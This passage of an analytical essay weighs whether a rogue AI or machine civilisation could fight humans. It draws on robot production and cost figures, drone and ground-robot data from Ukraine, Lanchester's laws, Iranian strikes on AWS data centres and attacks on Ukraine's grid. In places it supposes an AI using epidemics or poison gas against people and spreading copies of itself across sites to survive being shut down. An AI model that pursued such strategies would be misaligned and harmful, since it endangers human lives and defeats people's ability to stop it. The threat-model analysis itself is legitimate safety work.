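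The forecasts all show very fast growth in humanoid robot shipments. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 in 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. *2026年上半年全球人形機器人出貨量將超過2.2萬台 年增近300%*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives this as a rise of 210 percent, which implies about 16,000 in 2025 and a doubling time of about seven months. Smart Analytics Global forecasts around 60,000 for 2026 and half a million by 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). That would mean doubling every 16 months.

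The yearly doubling of Binder's automated economy falls between doubling in seven months and doubling every 16 months. But a much larger economy supplies the parts and the workers, as it does for solar panels and smartphones. Even 50,000 humanoids would be fewer than the British Army's regular soldiers.

Most of the new robots don't do industrial work either. Entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for more than 60 percent of shipments, manufacturing for 13 percent and logistics for 5 percent, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). That puts about 4,000 of the 22,000 in factories and warehouses. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent, but "commercial" might include robots hired for shows or to greet customers.

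The prices of some humanoid robots have fallen to about that of a car. Binder puts the G1 at around $13,500 and reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Coacci (2025) reported when orders opened that the American company 1X had also set a price of $20,000 for Neo, its humanoid for housework. These low prices are less of a bargain if the robots need constant help.

In the table, M marks a maker's claim and T marks a typical value rather than a test result. The typical values are only rough guides because the machines vary so much.

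| | Human | Humanoid robot | Wheeled or tracked robot | Small drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power drawn | 116 W on average | 111 W standing (G1); 173 W walking (X2-N) | 111 W rolling (X2-N) | 100–150 W in flight (T) |
| Work per charge or meal | Several hours; weeks of survival without food | 3.8 hours standing; about 2 hours in use (G1, M) | 3.8 hours rolling, if X2-N had the G1's battery | 30–45 minutes (T) |
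| Load carried | 20–30 kg for hours (T) | 2–3 kg per arm (G1, M) | Tens to hundreds of kg (T) | Under 1 kg (T) |
| Temperature | About −40 to 45 °C with clothing, water and shade (T) | About −20 to 60 °C for the battery in use (T) | The same battery limits (T) | About −10 to 40 °C (M) |
| Time between failures | Minor illness a few times a year (T) | No published figure from the BMW trial | No comparable test | No comparable test |
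| Who repairs it | The body itself, with some medical help | Technicians with spare parts | Technicians with spare parts | A user with spare parts |
| Working life | 40–50 years (T) | Unproven; Figure began retiring its fleet after an 11-month deployment | 5–15 years in industry (T) | Hundreds of flights (T) |
| Price | About $30 an hour to hire | $13,500 (G1); $20,000 (Neo, M) | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars (T) | $500–2,500 (T) |
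| Time to produce one | Nine months, then about 18 years | Agibot, the largest maker, shipped one every 27 minutes | Hours to days on an existing line (T) | A few hours by hand from finished parts (T) |

### Healing, spare parts and copied skills

A broken human forearm usually heals in two or three months with little more than food, rest and a splint. A robot's forearm can't heal, but a technician with a spare can replace it the same day, and can also build one working robot out of two broken ones. Robots therefore recover faster than wounded people as long as spare parts are available. Once the parts run out, every failure is permanent, and the human advantage grows with each month of fighting.

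Wear causes robots to fail even in the laboratory. *X2-N* reports 180 trials of the mechanism that switches the robot between wheels and feet. When the robot bore its full load, one in ten changes from wheels to feet failed, and the engineers attributed most of these failures to parts worn out by repeated use. Figure estimates that its robots took 1.2 million steps at BMW. A person who walks 5,000 steps a day takes that many in eight months, and human joints often last 70 years.

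People can also live off the land, eating thousands of kinds of plants and animals, and they don't need chip factories to produce new brains. They can tie a knot in the dark or find a loose screw by touch, which matters most in the irregular repair work that Lee expects will still require people.

Robots don't sleep, but they lose working time to charging. If a G1 worked for 3.8 hours and then charged for two, it would be active for about 16 hours a day, the same as a person who sleeps for eight. Swapping batteries avoids the wait but requires spare batteries and a person or machine to swap them.

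The robots' greatest advantage is probably that their skills can be copied. A surgeon or an experienced electrician takes about ten years to train, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once one robot can do a job, its software can be copied to every robot of the same type within hours. Their bodies still differ slightly, and the company Figure had to build calibration tools to make its robots perform alike. Robots that run the same software also share its faults, so a trick that fools one may fool all of them.

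### Disease, poisoned air and radiation

Germs and nerve agents would directly harm only the human side, because they don't affect motors. Electric robots can also work without oxygen. An AI that no longer needed human workers could therefore use an epidemic or poison gas without harming its own side. However, salt spray, corrosive gas and fine dust can damage machines.

A radiation dose of about 4 or 5 grays (the unit of absorbed radiation) kills roughly half of untreated people. Ordinary electronics often survive tens or hundreds of grays, so a robot can enter places that would kill a person. But radiation damage accumulates in the robot's chips, and a single particle can corrupt a calculation or crash a computer long before the chips wear out.

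In 2017 the operator of the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan withdrew a cleaning robot after about two hours because its camera was failing. At Chernobyl in 1986, radiation disabled a West German robot on the roof beside the destroyed reactor. Thousands of men then cleared the debris by hand, many of whom could work for only a minute or two. Humans had an advantage in this case because a state willing to harm its people can keep sending new ones.

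Engineers can protect machines from radiation better than they can protect people. Binder notes that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. Designers can keep the delicate parts behind a thick wall, or use special chips that tolerate far higher doses. Both add cost, and heavy shielding slows a walking robot and shortens its battery life. Radiation would therefore favour machines built to withstand it, but not necessarily the cheap humanoids that exist in large numbers.

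### What an hour of robot work costs

Binder's estimate that a robot could pay for itself in six weeks is easy to reproduce. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour saves its purchase price in 1,000 hours, or just under six weeks of continuous operation. At 40 hours a week, this would take 25 weeks.

This assumes that the robot lasts long enough, works as fast as a person and costs little to maintain. A fuller calculation is

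cost per hour = price ÷ working life + power + repair.

Electricity adds only 3 cents an hour, at 200 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the robot breaks down every 100 hours and each repair costs $300 in parts and labour, repairs add $3 an hour. The last column shows what it would cost the robot to do an hour of a person's work if it were seven times slower than the person, like the best model in Arkhangelskiy's test.

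| Robot's working life | Purchase cost per hour | With power and repair | Cost of one human hour's work at a seventh of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours (three weeks non-stop) | $60 | $63 | $441 |
| 5,000 hours (seven months) | $6 | $9 | $63 |
| 50,000 hours (almost six years) | $0.60 | $3.63 | $25 |

A robot that lasts 5,000 hours is much cheaper than a $30-an-hour worker if it works at human speed, but costs twice as much for the same work at a seventh of that speed. For a long-lived robot, repairs become the main expense. Over 50,000 hours, this robot would need 500 repairs costing a total of $150,000, five times its price.

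Human helpers can cost even more. If a robot needs a minute of help after every four minutes of work, its helper spends 12 minutes of each hour helping it, which adds another $6 an hour at the same wage. That equals the hourly purchase cost of a robot that lasts 5,000 hours.

How quickly today's industrial robots pay for themselves depends heavily on how many shifts they work. *The Robot That Pays for Itself, or Never Does*, an unsigned essay, gives the example of a $300,000 warehouse robot that replaces a $50,000-a-year worker on each shift and needs about $30,000 of maintenance a year. The robot pays for itself in 15 years if it works one shift a day, and in two and a half years if it works around the clock. The arithmetic is correct, though the essay is a weak source.

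Rental prices suggest the savings from robots are still modest. Sherwood News reports that Formic, a company near Chicago, rents out packing machines from $3,500 a month, compared with about $4,160 for a warehouse worker at $26 an hour. A customer running one shift a day saves about 16 percent. If the machine could run day and night for the same rent, it would cost less than $5 an hour. A machine civilisation would have enough work to keep robots running at all hours, so it would gain more from them than a small company with one shift does.

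### What it costs to raise a person

Raising a person takes far more money and time than building a robot. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 to bring up a child born in 2015 to the age of 17. Thirteen years of public school at roughly $17,000 a year add about $221,000. The total of about $455,000 would buy 15 of Binder's robots, and it doesn't include training for a particular job. Families in poorer countries spend much less, but raising a child takes them just as long.

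Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total, so their upbringing and schooling cost less than $6 per hour worked. The purchase cost of a robot that lasts 5,000 hours is about the same per hour.

Billions of adults already exist, so the money spent raising them wouldn't matter in a war. The US Army turns a recruit into an infantry soldier in 22 weeks. Humans could therefore expand their forces much faster than today's robot makers could, even though raising a replacement for each person killed would take about 18 years. That advantage would shrink as the number of robots grew, and fastest if the robots could also do the repairs.

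## The battlefield record of drones and ground robots

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the largest test so far of unmanned machines in combat. Its most common weapon is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small aircraft that carries explosives. The pilot steers it into the target while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. Both armies also send ground robots to the front. These are mostly low vehicles on wheels or tracks, and soldiers drive them by remote control.

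Most of the numbers come from the Ukrainian government, which has good reason to advertise its successes because it needs foreign money and weapons. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) gives a more balanced account. Watling works for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. His paper draws on regular visits to Ukrainian brigades, though he depends on them for access and much of his data.

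### Millions of small drones

Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 made 4.5 million FPVs in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. That is a 900-fold increase (Molloy mistakenly gives it as 900 percent), or a doubling every three to four months for three years. Matlack and Gill (2026), at the London School of Economics, expect Ukraine to make seven million drones of all kinds in 2026. That would mean a doubling time of about a year and a half, so growth has slowed considerably.

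Like the makers of humanoid robots, these companies depend on outside suppliers. Molloy describes a continuing effort to replace Chinese components with Ukrainian ones.

The drones are cheap. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry spent roughly $330 million on more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and jammers for front-line units, or about $1,800 each. Most FPV drones probably cost less, because ground robots, which can cost $30,000 each, raise the average.

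Drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and around 80 percent in 2025, according to French Institute of International Relations figures reported by Euromaidan Press (2026). A Latvian intelligence service estimates 70 to 80 percent for both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). These estimates may all come from the same Ukrainian data, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. The share also depends on what other weapons an army has. Senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told Watling that they use FPVs very inefficiently because they lack alternatives. If they had more artillery shells, the drones' share would fall even if the drones remained just as effective.

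Claims about destroyed equipment need more caution. Ukrainian officials say their drones struck more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2025 (Osborne, *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*). But Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine publicly claimed, because the Russians recovered and repaired many damaged guns. Ukraine's counts can also contradict each other. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the General Staff's separate tally was only 3,213 for the whole war. Some of the robots in the higher figure may have survived being hit.

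The effect on the battlefield is easier to verify than the number of kills. Ukrainian surveillance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander says that tanks no longer enter open fields. Watling describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukraine can systematically attack Russian forces.

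### How often drones get through

FPVs can't fly in bad weather, and they are fairly easy to shoot down. Jamming can keep radio-controlled FPVs out of an area entirely. Some drones avoid this by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Many targets are also too well protected for the small charge an FPV can carry.

Weather affects larger drones too. British intelligence said poor weather almost certainly caused Russian launches to fall from about 5,400 in November 2025 to 5,100 in December, according to Ukrinform's *In 2025, Russia launches five times more kamikaze drones against Ukraine*.

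Only about 10 percent of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which cites RUSI research. Against a heavily defended target, Ukraine often has to launch more than 100 drones just to exhaust the defences. Euromaidan Press (2025), citing a RUSI study, reports that Russia can protect its most important sites this heavily but can't defend everywhere. A low success rate may therefore be good enough for the attacker. Marcel Plichta studied Ukraine's one-way attack drones between June 2022 and January 2025 and found that they imposed severe costs on Russia even though its air defences could shoot them down.

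The record of a different weapon, the American GMLRS guided rocket, shows how fast people can adapt. According to Militarnyi, nearly 70 percent of the rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025. The data came from Ukraine's armed forces, which may have exaggerated the fall to encourage allies to send something better, but such a large fall is hard to explain by that alone.

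### The cost-exchange ratio

A weapon that usually fails can still be worth using if it is cheap enough. The cost-exchange ratio is the cost of a weapon divided by the cost of what it destroys, or of what stops it. A ratio well below 1 favours the side that uses the weapon.

Suppose an army attacks a $3 million tank with FPVs that cost $1,000 each. Watling reports that suitably modified armour can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable, so assume that destroying the tank takes 20 hits and that one drone in four gets through. The attacker needs 80 drones, and

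cost-exchange ratio = $80,000 ÷ $3,000,000 ≈ 0.03.

If the drones only damage the tank and its owner repairs it for $100,000, the ratio is 0.8 and the attack barely pays. Repairs like this are common. Watling observed a Ukrainian platoon that had been using four captured Russian tanks for over a year. The tanks took two to 12 hits in each operation and were still in good condition.

The economics of defending against drones depend on the interceptor. A long-range attack drone might cost $35,000, while an interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs roughly $4 million. If one missile stops one drone, the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's is about 0.009, so the defender spends more than $100 for every dollar the attacker spends. If two interceptor drones at $3,000 each can do the same job, the ratio rises to almost 6, and the attacker spends more than the defender.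 Ukrainian forces already find interceptor drones efficient against some long-range attack drones, according to Watling.

These ratios leave out the value of what the attacking drone would have hit. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $500 million power station. In a war against a machine civilisation, scarce parts might also matter more than prices. If the machines couldn't replace their chips, every drone they lost would reduce a limited supply, however little the drone had cost to assemble.

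### What ground robots have done

Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. News Anyway, a minor outlet, reports that Ukraine ordered another 25,000 in the first half of 2026 and aimed to produce 50,000 by the end of the year.

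Ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The Defence Ministry counts these missions in a system that gives units points for successes. Units can spend the points on equipment, so they have a reason to log every trip and perhaps to count some twice.

The vast majority of these missions are supply runs. Rivero writes that robots handle 90 percent of supply in the heavily contested cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, and that one robot can carry about 200 kilograms. People and trucks can no longer do this job safely because drones monitor the roads.

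Robots also evacuate wounded soldiers. Watling found that most units preferred robots for this, but soldiers quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) say robots account for at most 0.3 percent of all medical evacuations. Both statements could be true if suitable robots are rarely available, or if the total includes many transfers far from the front.

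In the best-known case of a robot holding a position, a single machine with a mounted machine gun did so for 45 days, according to one Ukrainian corps. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, so people had to service it about 22 times. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at RUSI, doubts that ground robots can generally hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry.

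He was speaking to CNN, whose report *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) also describes an assault in summer 2025 in which two Russian soldiers surrendered to robots and drones while the pilot was miles away. The Ukrainian commander calls it the first capture of a position and prisoners without infantry, a claim CNN says is hard to corroborate.

A larger attack may have failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) reports Russian claims that Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against a position near Lyman in the autumn of 2026, and that Russian drones drove them off. Neither the number of robots nor the result is confirmed. Both armies publicise their successes, so reports of robot assaults don't reliably show how often they succeed.

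### How long the robots last

Units lose around 10 to 15 percent of the ground robots they deploy, according to TechRadar, which puts the average price at about $30,000, or $50,000 with a machine gun. The article doesn't give a period for this loss rate. If it applies to each mission, a robot would last seven to ten missions on average, and losses at the $30,000 price would average $3,000 to $4,500 per robot per mission.

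At that rate, the 31,398 missions in October would have destroyed between about 3,100 and 4,700 robots. Production of 50,000 a year is about 4,200 a month, so the losses could have equaled nearly all of the factories' output. If 10 to 15 percent is instead the loss over several months, the fleet could grow quickly.

Some robots do better. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said his unit's robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving. That is impressive under fire, but it is only about 12 percent of the month.

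Losing a robot may still be worthwhile if it saves a soldier. Rivero reports that, according to the Ukrainian General Staff, robots have reduced casualties by up to 30 percent. But War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, attributes a figure of up to 30 percent to a 2024 General Staff model, which estimated how much systematic use of robots could reduce casualties. If this is the same figure, it is a forecast rather than a measured reduction.

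### The people behind each machine

Remote control moves soldiers away from danger but does not necessarily reduce the number an army needs. "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk," Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands ground robots, told the Kyiv Independent. He said each robot needs a crew.

In the units Watling observed, a driver far behind the front controls the robot, while a team in a dugout closer to the fighting maintains it. Other soldiers watch for danger with aerial drones. Rivero describes workshops of 10 to 12 people inside each unmanned systems battalion. They make spare parts, change radio frequencies and repair machines within hours. Mud, rough ground and mines wear out ground robots so quickly that Rivero thinks the robots would become disposable without these workshops.

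When a robot gets stuck or its battery runs out, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under threat from enemy drones to recover it, Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* reports. The unit described there had so few batteries that it spent hours recharging them while delivery requests piled up.

These accounts don't give a reliable number of people per robot. A driver might handle several supply runs in a shift, and one workshop serves many machines. But a robot that guards a position day and night would need at least three drivers working eight-hour shifts, plus people to repair and reload it. That is more than the two or three soldiers who usually occupy a small fighting position, although the drivers are much safer.

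Lack of training is another limit. A battalion commander told Euromaidan Press in June 2026 that most brigades had no working unit specialising in ground robots (*As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*). Many soldiers received robots before they knew how to plan missions for them. The shortage of trained people slowed the spread of robots, but the number of missions kept rising.

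Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, whose corps uses many robots, is more optimistic about saving manpower. According to the Lowy Institute, he thinks robots could reduce the need for front-line infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026, and eventually by up to 80 percent. His forecast covers only infantry, so many more drivers and mechanics could still be needed.

### How much the machines do alone

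People still control nearly all of these machines. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, Ukraine's armed ground robots can navigate and identify targets, but a human operator has to authorise every shot. DroneXL describes this as an ethical and legal choice rather than a technical limit.

Driving without an operator is still difficult for ground robots. In November 2026, UA.News reported that a Ukrainian ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention, but soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to make a three-dimensional model of it. An AI trying to advance into enemy territory would rarely have such a detailed map.

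RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that robots need a lot of computing power to find their way across a battlefield. A robot that carries its own computers is more complex and expensive, while one that relies on computers elsewhere needs a communication link that the enemy can interrupt. Russian jamming already disrupts Ukraine's links, and Rivero says Ukrainian jammers sometimes do too.

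Many newer FPVs can steer themselves over the last part of the flight. In August 2025, a Ukrainian drone commander told Watling that his pilots would never use one such system while they had a video link, because it was much less effective against most targets. The software may have improved a lot since then. Matlack and Gill cite an estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot, which suggests better AI pilots could make existing drones considerably more dangerous.

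### Lanchester's square law

If machines did replace the pilots, an army could use far more of them at once. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how much such an advantage in numbers might be worth. Suppose *H* humans fight *M* machines, each human destroys machines at a rate *h*, and each machine kills humans at a rate *m*. Then

dH/dt = −mM and dM/dt = −hH.

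Each side loses fighters in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. It follows that hH² − mM² stays the same throughout the battle, so

fighting strength = quality × number².

A larger army does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. An army outnumbered two to one therefore has to be four times as effective to force a draw, according to *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008).

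Suppose 2,000 robots fight 1,000 soldiers of equal quality until one side has nothing left. The robots win, and the number remaining is

√(2,000² − 1,000²) ≈ 1,732.

The robots lose only 268 of their number while killing 1,000 soldiers. If the soldiers were five times as effective, their strength would be 5 million against the robots' 4 million, and about 447 soldiers would survive.

Lanchester also described a linear law, under which strength is only quality times number. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the square law suits direct fire at visible targets, while linear laws suit ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire. The difference becomes enormous when one side greatly outnumbers the other:

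| Robots per soldier | Soldier quality needed for a draw: square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times a robot's | 2 times |
| 5 | 25 times | 5 times |
| 10 | 100 times | 10 times |

A robot army that doubled every year would be eight times as large after three years. Its strength would be 64 times as great under the square law, but eight times under the linear law.

Real battles provide mixed support for the Lanchester laws. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that the square law fits the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.94 for a logarithmic law and 0.90 for the linear law. Such different laws can all score highly because the number of American troops changed fairly smoothly over the 36 days. Earlier researchers found that the basic laws did not fit the 1943 battle of Kursk, which involved much larger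 armies.

Drone warfare matches some of the assumptions of Lanchester's square law. Watling observed that Ukrainian drone crews can see far more targets than they can hit, so more drones should mean more hits. But an FPV destroys itself when it attacks, whereas Lanchester's fighters keep shooting until they are killed. The front is also so dangerous that troops spread out in small groups, and an army can't use all its forces at once. The law also leaves out jamming, repairs and fresh supplies. It helps explain why a large robot army would be dangerous, but it can't predict who would win a long war.

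### What would change without human crews

The war in Ukraine supports the case for the machine side in two ways. Cheap drones have made a wide strip of land deadly for the soldiers of a large, well-armed state, and robots have taken over much of the supply work there. An AI wouldn't need better weapons than these to inflict heavy losses on anyone attacking its territory.

An AI could also do without many of the people who now support the drones. Piloting is mostly watching a screen and sending commands. If an AI could do this well, copies of it would end the shortage of trained pilots and the need for shifts. If it ran on the drones themselves and needed no communication links, the drones would also be much harder to jam.

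Nobody in Ukraine has shown that robots can recover a damaged vehicle, find the fault, make a part and send the vehicle back out. Factories, power supplies and battery charging also depend on people. A machine army that began a war before solving these problems could fight hard for a few weeks, but its losses would soon exceed what it could replace.

Humans would adapt too, and they would have drones of their own. Russia reduced Ukraine's advantage by copying its methods. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) judges that by May 2026 Ukraine had regained an overall advantage in drones, but that neither army could yet manoeuvre on a large scale. Drones have so far helped both sides hold territory more than take it. The same effect would help people contain a rogue AI, but would make it harder for them to storm places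 where it was already established.

An AI might adapt faster than either army has. Molloy describes innovation cycles that take weeks, and an AI could shorten them where new software was enough, but new hardware would still take time to manufacture.

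## What damage to power grids and data centres has done

Drones larger than those used at the Ukrainian front can reach power stations and data centres far behind it. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit cloud data centres in the Persian Gulf region, the closest thing so far to an attack on AI hardware. Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid has lasted much longer and gives better evidence about repair.

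### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers and storage in groups of data centres called regions. A region has several "availability zones", each with one or more data centres, so a customer's software can keep running in one zone if another fails. AWS opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022.

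The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states. The next afternoon, objects struck an AWS data centre in the UAE and started a fire. According to the AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, firefighters shut off the building's power and its generators. On-site generators can keep a data centre running when the grid fails, but these could not do so during the fire.

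AWS confirmed on 2 March that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE, and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune (2026) reports that AWS described structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military.

The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. The third kept running, but some of its services were also disrupted. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* lists disruption to virtual servers, file storage, databases and the control panel that customers use to manage them. Some banks had trouble operating. AWS worked on storage and databases first because many of its other services rely on them. It also changed its software to reduce errors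 before the buildings were repaired, but warned that some services would not fully return until then.

AWS told customers to back up their data and consider moving to other regions. Amazon later said that many were already running their applications from other parts of the world. An Associated Press report, used in Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*, quotes Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame as saying that AWS can normally shift work away from a failed data centre, but that losing several at once could cause serious problems. This happened in Bahrain in April, when the war disrupted a second zone and the whole AWS region became unavailable.

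AWS gave its fullest account of the losses on 15 September. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting, says most customers in Bahrain had moved before the second zone failed, and that AWS had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved. AWS said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". In the UAE, it could not restore anything that customers had kept only in one of the three zones.

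Most customers had resumed operations elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach, according to an AWS notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE but gave no completion date, and it promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. It did not publish how many computers it had lost or how many customers had lost data.

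Outages from ordinary faults are much shorter than those in the Gulf, where some services were still offline after more than seven months. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* describes two power or cooling failures at Microsoft data centres in 2026 that lasted 20 and 22 hours.

An AI with copies elsewhere would survive the loss of a region, as most of Amazon's customers did. But those customers could move to intact computers owned by Amazon, which planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Haranas also quotes the head of an AWS partner firm, who says computing capacity has become scarce. An AI under attack everywhere could keep its files but have fewer and fewer computers to run on.

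### Building more, and spreading out

EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite the attacks, further fighting and much higher insurance costs. In September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. But Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, says the boards of several developers have become more cautious about new commitments.

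Governments and companies are mostly responding by spreading their data centres across more sites. The UAE had planned a single 26-square-kilometre AI campus that would use 5 gigawatts; one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is now considering a network of sites across the country, though the first gigawatt, already under construction, would stay at the original site. Oracle has added data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia and is reluctant to disclose all their locations, an executive told The National (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). He also said customers were interested in "digital embassies", which would let a government move its services to another country in an emergency and keep legal control of them.

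The UAE is also considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that operators have many ways to protect a data centre, but that these are expensive. Before the war, he opposed building AI data centres in the Middle East, so he is not a neutral judge of the economics, but burying a building seems unlikely to be cheap.

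A machine civilisation could disperse in the same way, though it would lose some performance. Training a large model involves many chips that constantly exchange data, which is easier when they are close together. Running a finished model takes fewer chips, so an AI could spread copies of itself over many sites more easily than it could spread the training of its successor.

### Four years of attacks on Ukraine's grid

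Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system since 2022. Ukraine's energy ministry counted 4,500 attacks in 2025, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. The International Energy Agency cites these figures in *Energy System Resilience*, a study of what other countries can learn from Ukraine.

Ukraine lost 9 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 alone, half of its peak winter consumption. EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, estimates that Ukraine restored only about 5 of more than 25 lost gigawatts in two years. In mid-January 2026 the country needed 18 gigawatts and could supply about 11.

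Households went without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, an average of more than five hours a day. That winter, parts of Kyiv had no electricity for 17 hours or more a day. Yet the grid kept working because its operators cut off districts in turn. A system with 11 of the 18 gigawatts it needs can give everyone some electricity, unless the distribution equipment also fails.

Repair crews have restored power quickly. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, reconnected nearly 8 million households in November 2026, its highest monthly figure of the war, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record*. Nearly 4 million of these were in the Odesa region, which had fewer than 2.5 million inhabitants before the invasion, so DTEK must have counted many households several times as Russia kept cutting them off. It has repaired some facilities dozens of times.

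*Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that local repairs around Kyiv were taking about four days that month. Repairing power stations takes much longer, and Russia can undo the work in a night. Kyiv's mayor said in October that attacks had destroyed the city's own generating capacity despite repairs since the previous winter, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii*. The city's three main plants, which also supply heat, had a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts.

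The weather matters nearly as much as the attacks. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, modelled the winter of 2026–27, and UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* gives the results:

| Winter 2026–27 | Largest shortage | Hours with a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Mild weather, no serious new damage | 2.57 GW | 290 (8 percent) |
| Heavier attacks | 5.67 GW | 2,464 (68 percent) |
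| New damage and three days at −20 °C | 6.67 GW | Not given |

Attacks that cost the attacker far less than the victim are sometimes called asymmetric sabotage. Whether Russia's campaign qualifies depends on which losses are counted. At the $35,000 assumed earlier for a long-range drone, 50,000 drones would cost $1.75 billion, and 1,800 missiles at $1 million each would bring the total to $3.55 billion. The World Bank put Ukraine's urgent energy repairs for 2026 at $4.9 billion, which is moderately more. Long-term rebuilding would cost far more, about $91 billion, and neither figure includes what factories and households lost while they had no power.

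### A blackout without damage

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal, home to more than 50 million people, lost nearly all their electricity within seconds. The voltage on the grid had risen too high, so power plants disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection made the remaining grid less stable.

Almost all the equipment still worked, however. The operators restarted the grid with electricity from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start without an outside supply. Portugal had its power back around midnight, and Spain's main grid was running again by about four in the morning, less than 16 hours after the collapse. The blackouts that hackers have caused in Ukraine also ended within hours.

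Hospitals and data centres largely got through the Iberian blackout on generators. A similar blackout would at most interrupt an AI. It would help people stop a rogue AI only if they had a plan for those hours, such as entering its buildings and removing the computers.

### How long a repair takes

The contrast between Iberia and Ukraine comes down largely to the time needed to get damaged equipment working again. Suppose a site runs for a certain time after each repair before the next attack hits it. Then

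share of time in operation = running time ÷ (running time + repair time).

A damaged power line might take four days to repair. A large transformer, which changes the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, might take two weeks to replace if there is a spare nearby, but two years if somebody has to order and build a new one.

| Running time before the next hit | Four-day repair | Two weeks with a stored spare | Two years without one |
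|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 88 percent | 68 percent | 4 percent |
| Six months | 98 percent | 93 percent | 20 percent |
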